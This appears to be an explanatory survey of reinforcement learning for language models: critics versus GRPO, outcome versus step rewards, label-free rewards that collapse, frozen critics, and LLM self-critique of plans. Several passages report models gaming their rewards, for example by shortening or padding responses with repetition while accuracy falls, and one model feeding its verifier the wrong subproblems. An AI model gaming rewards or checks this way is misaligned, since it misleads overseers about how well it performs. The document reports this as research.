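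In November 2026, Wei and colleagues reported more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and considered the resources that training requires. They varied the number of attempts per update (the *batch size*) and how heavily PPO relied on its critic's later estimates.

| Task | Smaller batches | Largest batches |
|---|---|---|
| Short maths problems | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9–2.7 points (4 or 16 attempts) | GRPO level or ahead (1,024 or 4,096 attempts) |
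| Agents running commands in a terminal | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 or 512 attempts) | All within 0.6 points (2,048 attempts) |

They explain this pattern by measuring how closely each update points in the direction that would improve the policy fastest. With B attempts, the expected cosine between the two directions is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine for an infinitely large batch and ν measures the noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 attempts, PPO's cosine is about 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.16. The two are equal at about 5,700 attempts, and at 65,536 attempts GRPO's is 0.97 and PPO's is 0.80. Larger batches average out the noise but cannot correct bias from the critic's errors. Wei and colleagues found that a version of PPO that relied less on later estimates lost less accuracy and stayed competitive at larger batch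 sizes.

Longer tasks increase the noise, because training spreads one result over more actions. On a simulated pendulum, GRPO needed a batch of 4 attempts to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 attempts when they lasted 25 steps, and 65,536 when they lasted 200.

A critic can save a lot of computing time when each attempt takes heavy computation. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached the same accuracy as PPO with 18–29% less computing time. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critics also had information the agent lacked, such as the hidden tests and the target state, so critics without it might have helped less.

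In all these experiments, the critics kept learning from checked results, which corrected their estimates. A frozen critic used as the only reward would not get this correction.

### Is it harder to learn from outcomes than from steps?

A critic trained on outcomes can make better use of them, but they are its only source of information about success. A human who labels each step may add information that the outcomes don't provide. Whether a learner needs those labels is partly a mathematical question.

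Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed dataset that records the steps of each attempt but only the total reward. The learner fits a reward to each step so that the rewards along an attempt add up to the recorded total. It then trains on these fitted rewards as if they were real measurements. For any policy, the resulting error in its estimated return is at most a constant times

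H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did.

Surprisingly, C compares single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, the data comes from random choices, and the state records only how many choices the agent has made. A policy that always chooses correctly takes each correct action twice as often as the data does, so C is 2. But it produces the full correct sequence about a million times as often (2²⁰), so a guarantee based on whole attempts would be useless.

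The fitted rewards could be too high early in an attempt and too low later and still give the right total, because the errors cancel. Attempts that pass through the same state combine different beginnings with different endings. If the totals are right for all the combinations, the error before that state must be nearly the same for every beginning, and the error after it must offset it for every ending. The errors therefore also cancel when a new policy recombines familiar parts, so the fitted rewards give an accurate total for that policy too.

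This helps less with language models, where the state is usually the entire text so far, so two attempts that begin differently never reach the same state. As Jia and colleagues note, C then essentially becomes the ratio for whole attempts. Learning from step-level rewards also depends on C, so the two kinds of supervision remain comparable, but neither has a strong guarantee. Even with good coverage, the number of attempts the bound requires grows as H³. Learning from outcomes can therefore be "no harder up to polynomial factors" and still need far more data in practice.

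In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the result to learners that collect their own data. If a task has good coverage, learning from outcomes takes at most about H times as many attempts as their bound for learning from step rewards. They also construct a two-step task without good coverage, in which outcome-only learning needs exponentially more attempts.

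In this task, the agent first picks a direction a, represented by a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The best choice is a hidden direction v. Writing x for the cosine between a and v, the average rewards for the two steps are

first step: [max(0, x − b) + x + 1] / 3

second step: [1 − x] / 3

The x and −x cancel in the total, leaving 2/3 + max(0, x − b)/3. With b = 2/3, a choice with x = 0 earns 0.33 at each step, and a choice with x = 0.6 earns 0.53 and then 0.13. An agent that receives the step rewards can tell that the second choice is closer to v, and can find v in a number of attempts that grows only as d². An agent that receives only the total gets 0.67 on average with either choice. The total rises only when the agent picks v itself, and then it is 0.78. The construction allows up to 1.5^(d/2) candidate directions, or about 640 million when d = 100, and this agent has to try them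 almost one by one.

The two results differ in their assumptions about coverage. Each direction in Chen and colleagues' example leads to its own state, so no dataset of reasonable size covers them all, and C grows exponentially with d. Step rewards still make the task easy because they have a simple mathematical form, which lets the agent generalise from a few directions to the rest. Adding the rewards together destroys this form, and no critic trained on the totals could recover it. The example is artificial, since it depends on the informative parts of the two rewards cancelling exactly, but language models also rely on generalisation in situations their data doesn't cover.

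An agent that estimates each step's reward from totals can also settle on a worse option because it explores too little. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the first step is worth 0.20 and the second offers a choice between 0.20 and 0.19. If the agent has only ever taken the 0.19 option, its total of 0.39 also fits a rival explanation in which the first step is worth 0 and the two options are worth 0.38 and 0.39. An agent that adopts this explanation will keep taking the same option and never discover that the other gives a total of 0.40. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together and favouring explanations that predict a higher return, which leads the agent to try the other option.

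### Training a step-level evaluator on outcomes

In maths, outcome labels alone can teach a model to find wrong steps. Fan and colleagues gave a language model solutions labelled only as right or wrong. The model reasoned about each solution, marked each step as valid or invalid, and predicted whether the whole solution was right. Only this last prediction affected its reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On similar tests with records of agents' actions, its accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

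Their analysis suggests a reason for the difference. Measured in bits, the information about the steps in the model's written reasoning is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (entropy of the model's error rate) − (uncertainty about the outcome once the validity of every step is known)

If the outcome is initially a coin flip (1 bit), the model is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing which steps are valid would leave 0.1 bits of doubt about the outcome, then the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps' validity. In maths, the validity of the steps nearly settles whether the answer is right, so the remaining doubt is small. An agent can succeed after a bad step or fail without one, which increases that doubt and weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also disappears if the model can guess the outcome from a superficial feature of the solution.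 It covers only the information in the reasoning, so the model could still mark individual steps incorrectly.

### Adding a learned value without changing the best policy

Designers can also turn a value estimate into extra rewards for each step. Extra rewards are risky in general, as in the example of the chess program rewarded for capturing pieces. *Potential-based shaping* avoids the problem by adding a bonus of γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to each reward, where the *potential* Φ can be any function of the state, including a learned value estimate.

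Over H steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴴΦ(s_H) − γᴴ⁻¹Φ(s_H₋₁)] = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γᴴΦ(s_H) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if Φ is badly wrong. *VPFlow* credits this result to Andrew Ng and colleagues (1999). For a task that ends, designers can get the same effect by setting Φ to zero at the end. If Φ counts captured pieces in chess, this cancels all the program's capture bonuses when the game ends.

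The same cancellation explains which learned scores can serve as step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, lead to the same best policy as the original reward. Action values, which estimate the chance of success after each step, may lead to a different one. Suppose a solver can choose method A, which succeeds 80% of the time however the solver finishes, or method B, which has one finish that always works and one that never does. The scores come from a policy that makes every choice at random.

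| Choices | True chance of success | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, either finish | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Method B, good finish | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Method B, bad finish | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.15 − 0.5 = −0.65 |

Training on action values favours method A because it counts A's high chance of success twice. Training on advantages favours B with the good finish, because the advantages always add up to the true chance of success minus 0.65, the random policy's average. This guarantee applies only to the sum, so a solver that picked each step by that step's advantage would still start with A.

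A planner with a limited horizon stops before the last potential has faded or reached zero, so the term γᴴΦ(s_H) remains in the score and depends on where the plan ends. VPFlow's planner uses its learned value estimate as the potential and usually looks 16 steps ahead with γ = 0.99. With these settings, a plan's score equals the predicted rewards plus 0.85 times the value estimate for the final state, minus the estimate for the current state. The planner assigns a reward of −1 to every imagined step, so the rewards are the same for all plans and only the final estimate affects the ranking. If that estimate is too high by 2 for one plan, the plan's score is 1.7 too high, and no later term cancels the error.

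In VPFlow's tests on four groups of tasks with camera images, this score still led to success rates 2.0 to 7.7 percentage points higher than the better of two alternatives, which used the average or the highest value estimate along the plan.

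## Can a model's own judgment replace outcome rewards in training?

The critics described so far kept learning from checked results. Checking requires an answer key for a maths problem or tests for a program, and both get harder to write as problems approach the limits of human expertise. Developers have therefore looked for rewards that need no answer key. Some reward a language model for being confident, or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. Others freeze a critic that has already learned from checked results and use its scores as the reward. Developers can also run an outside check that works without a known answer, such as testing a proposed integral numerically.

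Confidence rewards, frozen critics and numerical checks use different amounts of outcome information, though researchers often describe all three as label-free or unsupervised. Confidence rewards use none, a frozen critic uses past outcomes, and a numerical check produces a new outcome for every attempt.

### How self-agreement sharpens a model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the majority-vote reward. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The model attempts a problem several times, and an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before the update. At the optimum, the quantity

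r − β · log(new probability / old probability)

must be the same for every response, or moving probability from one response to another would raise the total. Each new probability is therefore the old one times e^(r/β), rescaled so that they all sum to 1. If the most common answer had probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64 after one full update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. Each update multiplies the answer's odds by about 2.72. The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong answer that starts at 0.40 rises just as much. Researchers call this process *sharpening*.

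In practice, each training step moves the model only part of the way toward the optimum. When He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, the most common answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems, and the model gives it with probability 0.4 on each of them. On the other problems, it gives the right answer with probability 0.2. Before training, a single attempt succeeds 32% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer and succeeds 60% of the time. If each problem sharpened independently, accuracy would rise to the level of the original model's majority vote and stay there. In real training, accuracy has sometimes exceeded this prediction and sometimes fallen short of it.

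A model trained on its own majority vote sometimes outperforms that vote. He et al. used majority-vote rewards to train two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US maths competition, without the answers. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then averaged 48.9% per attempt, although its majority vote before this training had never scored above 38.4%. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 68.1%, compared with a highest majority-vote score of 50.8% before training. Training on one problem evidently changes the answers to others. In a separate test, they trained a model on single problems where the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

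### Rise and collapse

Longer training on more problems gives worse results than predicted. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked as well as rewards based on the true answers, or slightly better. Then accuracy on three test sets fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the sampling temperature, the number of attempts, the batch size or the KL penalty mostly changed when the decline began. With the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

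The researchers used a confidence reward to train the same model separately on each of 25 problems, drawn at random from a different set, MATH500. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The result depended mainly on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

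They also compared five rewards on the full problem set. Several use *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
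| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short responses. A response of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, scores 0.35, while a response of a hundred such tokens scores 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty on length, but repeated text is easy to predict, so padding a response with repetition raises its average.

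Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already found in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that confidence rewards improved most of their models for about 20 steps, after which the models declined and ended up scoring below where they started. The researchers sorted one model's answers to 500 maths problems by correctness and by format, since the grader accepted only answers in a marked box.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
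|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the model learned to put its answers in the box but did not solve any more problems. After the next 20, it gave 28 fewer right answers. (The reported total for step 40 is 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in the breakdown.)

Words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal that a model is rechecking an earlier step, became rarer during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models at first became less hesitant, which helped them finish within the length limit, but later settled on answers too quickly. Models already trained to follow instructions improved little. A model specialised in maths kept improving throughout training, perhaps because its confident answers were more often right.

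The time a model takes to collapse under majority-vote training may help predict how much it would gain from training with true answers. Across seven models, He and colleagues found that those that took longer to collapse gained more. Measuring this time took less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs it would replace, and required no answer key.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

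In experiments by He and colleagues, majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, accuracy on two other test sets still improved. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism based on the parameters that problems share. In the simplest version, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

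zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only that problem. The parameter v affects all of them, as a general preference for small numbers might, and λ sets how strongly. If F(z) is the average push that a majority vote gives a problem, training changes the log-odds at a rate of

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

where η is the step size. The first term sharpens each problem separately, and it shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't shrink, because every problem trains the shared parameter.

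When half the problems favour each answer, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel. With votes among three attempts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer. F rises with z while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, so a small shift towards the first answer strengthens the pushes in its favour and weakens those against it. A slight imbalance therefore grows until most problems have moved outside this range, and then fades. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. If it grows enough, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

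In simulations, the collapse occurred when

λ² · N · ln(F\* / F₀)

exceeded about 2.6. F₀ is the push at the start of training, and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. If λ = 0.1 and each problem's preferred answer starts at a probability of 0.62, the threshold is about 500 problems. If the preferred answers start at 0.73, it is about 4,500. Doubling λ divides the threshold by roughly four. Above a starting probability of 0.79, the simplified model predicts no collapse for any number of problems.

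Ding then trained a small neural network to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version, whose structure cancelled any push that was the same for all inputs, never collapsed. Adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. Because the experiment removed and then restored the supposed cause, it is good evidence for the mechanism in this task.

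The theory is much less reliable as a forecast. Its best predictions from the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. According to the theory, one network should have been safe because almost none of its answers started in the unstable range, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because a different shared pattern took over.

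The theory also implies that taking votes among more attempts should make collapse less likely. In experiments by He and colleagues, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with 8. This doesn't contradict the theory outright, since a collapse can be less likely overall and still happen sooner when it does occur, but the two are in tension.

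### Training against a frozen critic

A critic trained on outcomes contains information that a model's confidence may lack. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether that information is enough to train on, with a method they call Reward-Free Policy Optimization. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems with ordinary PPO. Over 800 steps, the critic learned from 563,200 verified attempts. They then froze the critic, took the policy from step 700, and trained that policy further with the critic's scores as the only reward.

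The critic scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from telling easy problems from hard ones. Accuracy was 84% when both attempts were at the same problem. After reading only the first 256 tokens of a response, the critic was still about 96% accurate across problems, but close to chance between attempts at the same problem.

The critic's raw scores made a bad reward. When attempts at the same problem had the same result, the critic tended to score longer ones lower. In an early run that rewarded the raw score, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Accuracy fell by 17 points in that time and by 32 points by step 230, while the scores rose. In a later run with the final critic and no length correction, responses became 35% shorter in 87 steps.

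Li and colleagues next subtracted a correction for length and used the remaining score as a continuous reward. In the version with the strongest correction, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from about 21% to a peak of 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with true labels. Accuracy then fell to 16.2%. Responses grew until nearly all reached the length limit, and the number of times a response restated its answer rose from about 2 to 68. The 29.2% peak is partly luck, since it is the best of many noisy tests on 30 problems. Adjusting for this lowers it to 25.7%, still above the adjusted peaks of the stable runs.

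In the stable version, a response earns 1 if its corrected score is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise, so raising a score already above the cutoff earns nothing more. Li and colleagues set the correction and the cutoff using 512 labelled attempts, and the resulting rule agreed with the true labels on 93.4% of them. Three runs with this reward lasted between 310 and 378 steps without collapsing. The table compares one checkpoint from each kind of training, taken after 300 steps. AMC is an easier maths competition than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

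| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7% | 21.0% | 71.4% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| True labels | 25.2% | 21.7% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| True labels on a random half | 22.7% | 21.2% | 72.8% | 48.5% | 41.3% |
| Frozen critic only | 25.4% | 21.7% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the frozen critic matches supervised training. But true labels added only 1.8 points, so this is a weak test of whether the critic can replace them. The policy trained with the critic gained 1.1 points on average and ended below its starting point on AMC, a set of only 40 problems. On the training problems, true labels raised the success rate from 52.2% to 55.8%, while the critic raised it from about 52% to 53–54%. The results show that the policy can train against the frozen critic for 300 steps without getting worse on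 average, but not that it learns as much as it would from labels.

### Does a frozen critic replace outcomes or store them?

The 300 steps without labels used 307,200 attempts, a little over half the number of verified attempts that had trained the critic. The starting policy had also learned from most of those verified attempts. All of the critic's information about success came from earlier checks, so the method is better described as storing the outcome signal than as replacing it.

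Reusing a trained critic can still save computation. Each 300-step run took 281 hours of GPU time instead of 388 because the critic was not updated. The first stage of training, which produced the critic, took about 940 hours. It would take about nine such runs to save that much time, but the first stage also produced the starting policy, which the developers would have needed anyway.

The critic can also score a response before it ends, which the answer checker cannot do. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the training responses were unfinished. Under this limit, policies trained against the frozen critic averaged 47.6% in regular tests, compared with 46.6% for PPO with true labels. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of responses finished, and the critic had not been trained on similar responses. Only about a fifth of the responses it scored above the cutoff were correct.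 After training under this limit, the policy finished more problems within it, but its accuracy with a normal limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

The yes-or-no reward also became more lenient during training. The share of responses that earned it exceeded the true success rate by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at first and by 4.5 to 5.4 points at step 300. The critic still ranked responses about as well as before, so the cutoff had become too low for the new policy. Using true labels for a random half of the attempts kept the gap to 1.3 points. Correcting a frozen critic's errors therefore requires fresh outcomes, though perhaps fewer than training from scratch would.

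All of these experiments used maths problems and a single model size. It is unknown how long the stored signal would last if the policy improved substantially or moved to another subject.

### Outside checks without an answer key

Some problems let a program check a solution without a known answer. He et al. give examples from earlier work, in which a program evaluates a proposed integral at sample points, runs generated code against tests, or checks a formal proof. These methods save human labelling, but an outside program still supplies an outcome reward. A proof checker doesn't become less accurate as proofs become more sophisticated, but somebody has to find tasks that can be checked this way.

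Their own experiment is harder to classify. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). A short program can check a solution exactly, but in the method they call self-verification, the model under training apparently reads its own solution, follows a list of checks in a prompt, and answers true or false. The reward therefore comes from a learned evaluator that changes as the model trains. They still group it with external rewards because checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

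The model's own judgment worked far better as a reward than confidence did with the same two base models. The reward's agreement with the true result dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one.

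The experiment suggests that a model's judgment is more useful as a reward when it answers a separate, easier question than when it only measures confidence. Countdown suits this approach especially well because checking an answer takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A model judging its own long proof might repeat the mistakes it made when writing it.

### Buying a few true labels

Developers can also keep the majority vote for most problems and use true answers for some. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse. When they left out every problem the majority got wrong, training became stable. This test required knowing all the answers, so it could help diagnose the problem but couldn't serve as a remedy.

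Some wrong majority answers do more damage than others. Wang and colleagues measure this by computing GRPO's advantages twice, once from the majority answer and once from the true one, and taking the distance between the two lists. Suppose four attempts give the answers 7, 7, 9 and 12. The majority answer is 7, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the true answer is 9, the advantages should have been −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58, and the distance is about 3.6. If the true answer is 15, no attempt is right, so all the true advantages are zero and the distance is 2. A label is therefore more useful when the right answer is among the attempts but in the minority than when no attempt is right.

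Computing this distance requires the label, so their method, CARE, predicts the distance before obtaining one. A small network estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE trains on the majority answers rated most likely to be right, giving less weight to those with lower ratings. For the other problems, a second network predicts the distance, and CARE requests labels where the prediction is highest. It leaves the remaining problems out of training. Both networks keep learning from the new labels.

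The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, with a budget of labels for 20% of the training problems.

| Model size | Before training | Majority vote only | 20% random labels | 20% chosen by CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

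Random labels made almost no difference because the wrong majority answers on the other 80% of problems still caused a collapse. Random labels had worked better with the frozen critic, probably because it was more accurate than a majority vote and was used on fewer of the attempts.

Leaving problems out seems to be as important as choosing the labels well. The models did better when Wang and colleagues trained them on only the randomly labelled 20% than when they also used the majority answers. Another version chose its labels using the real distances, which CARE can only estimate, but kept all the other majority answers. It scored 22.8%, 35.0% and 39.5% on the three models, below CARE on all three. For the model with 4 billion parameters, CARE did best when it kept the majority answer on only 25% of problems. With the labelled 20%, that left more than half of the problems unused.

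With a larger budget, the smallest model needed true labels for 40% of the problems to match training with all of them.

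## Can a language model check its own plans?

A language model can also check its own work after training, when its weights no longer change. If it predicts that a plan would fail, it can write another before anyone acts on the first. Researchers call this *self-critique*, and it seemed promising because checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. In 2023 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the model was poor at checking its own plans.

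### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 proposed a plan, then judged in a separate query whether the plan was valid. If it found a fault, it described the fault and tried again, up to 15 times. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt and 55 with self-critique. It solved 88 when VAL, a program that checks a plan exactly by following its actions one at a time, judged the plans instead.

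Most of GPT-4's errors in checking plans were false approvals. It approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati added three tasks in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that the model solved.

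| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact checker that names the first error | Exact checker, 15 attempts without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and rejected at least 95% of correct answers. It then gave worse answers until it ran out of attempts. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

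For the last column, Stechly and colleagues repeated the same prompt until the checker accepted an answer. This kept most of the benefit, so they concluded that the improvement came mainly from making many guesses and checking them reliably. Blocksworld was a partial exception, since accuracy was 87% when GPT-4 was told the first error in its plan and 60% when it was told only that the plan was wrong.

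### Letting outside checkers decide

The group proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and outside checkers decide whether to accept them. If a checker finds a fault, the system asks the model for another plan, with or without describing the fault. For a formal planning problem, VAL can do all the checks. For practical tasks, Stechly and colleagues expect to need several partial checkers, and would accept a plan when all of them agree. A travel planner might have one program that adds up the costs and another that compares the connections with a timetable.

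Exact checkers reject invalid plans even when the language model proposing them is poor, just as a bad heuristic doesn't make a classical planner return an invalid plan. This guarantee covers only the requirements that the checkers test. If nobody has written a check for wheelchair access, the travel planner may return a trip that a wheelchair user can't take.

### Do the older results still hold?

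Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues obtained much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They prompted the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they were met, and write out the resulting state. The model could revise its plan up to ten times. The last column gives the gain from self-critique as a share of the gain from an exact checker.

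| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact checker | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

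By the same measure, GPT-4 had achieved 31% of the possible gain on Blocksworld in 2023. False approvals were still the most common error, and self-critique helped least on the harder version of Mini-Grid, where a robot has to find its way through rooms with keys.

The prompt made a large difference. On Blocksworld problems with 3–7 blocks, the full instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4% when Bohnet and colleagues removed the definitions of the actions, 64.0% when they also removed the step-by-step procedure, and 57.5% with only a general request to verify the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues had given GPT-4 the rules and left the form of its critique open, so some of the 2023 failure may have come from the prompt. The model also matters, since the smaller Gemma 2 gained nothing on Blocksworld from Bohnet and colleagues' method.

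More recent models need less help to check plans. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) tested models on plans from PlanBench, a benchmark from Kambhampati's group. GPT-5 judged 99.6% of the plans correctly, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o. The reported figures imply that GPT-5 approved only about 0.5% of the invalid plans. The plans came from a fixed dataset, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-5 would find mistakes in its own plans.

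Models have also become much better at proposing plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench tasks, with or without formal planning tools. GPT-5.4 still did much better with the tools, reaching 100% on three of the four tasks.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on far harder problems than PlanBench's. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems without any tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

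So language models can now usefully check their own plans for small formal puzzles, but the evidence for long plans is thinner. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard invalid plans, so their results don't show whether the models could have detected the failures themselves. *As Expected?* (November 2026) tested Qwen3.6-Flash on agent tasks, where it predicted the result of an action and then judged whether the observed result matched. The model was right in 202 of 232 easy cases but only 44 of 68 hard ones, where it had to interpret how objects had changed.

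Adding an exact checker doesn't always help if a language model produces the checker's input. Ramani and colleagues also had GPT-5 translate each plan and its goal into a formal model, which an exact program then verified. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 95.9%, even after they excluded the 7% of cases with no usable result. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes the same weakness in other systems. In one, the verifier passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

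### What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

The simplest way to use a verifier is to draw attempts until it accepts one. Suppose that 5% of attempts are correct, and that the verifier passes all of them but also passes 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are right. In general, this share is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

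where p is the fraction of attempts that are correct, t is the chance that the verifier passes a correct attempt, and f is the chance that it passes a wrong one. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. The table shows what the system returns if it stops at the first accepted answer and gives no answer when the verifier accepts none.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer, flawed verifier | Wrong answer, flawed verifier | Right answer, exact checker |
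|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 19% | 36% | 23% |
| 20 | 33% | 63% | 64% |
| 100 | 34% | 66% | 99% |

With the flawed verifier, allowing more than 20 attempts barely helps. Best-of-N sampling has the same limit if the verifier can't distinguish correct answers from the wrong ones it also approves. Lowering the false approval rate to 0.5%, the rate for GPT-5 on PlanBench, would make 91% of accepted answers correct. Raising the share of correct attempts from 5% to 50% would have about the same effect.

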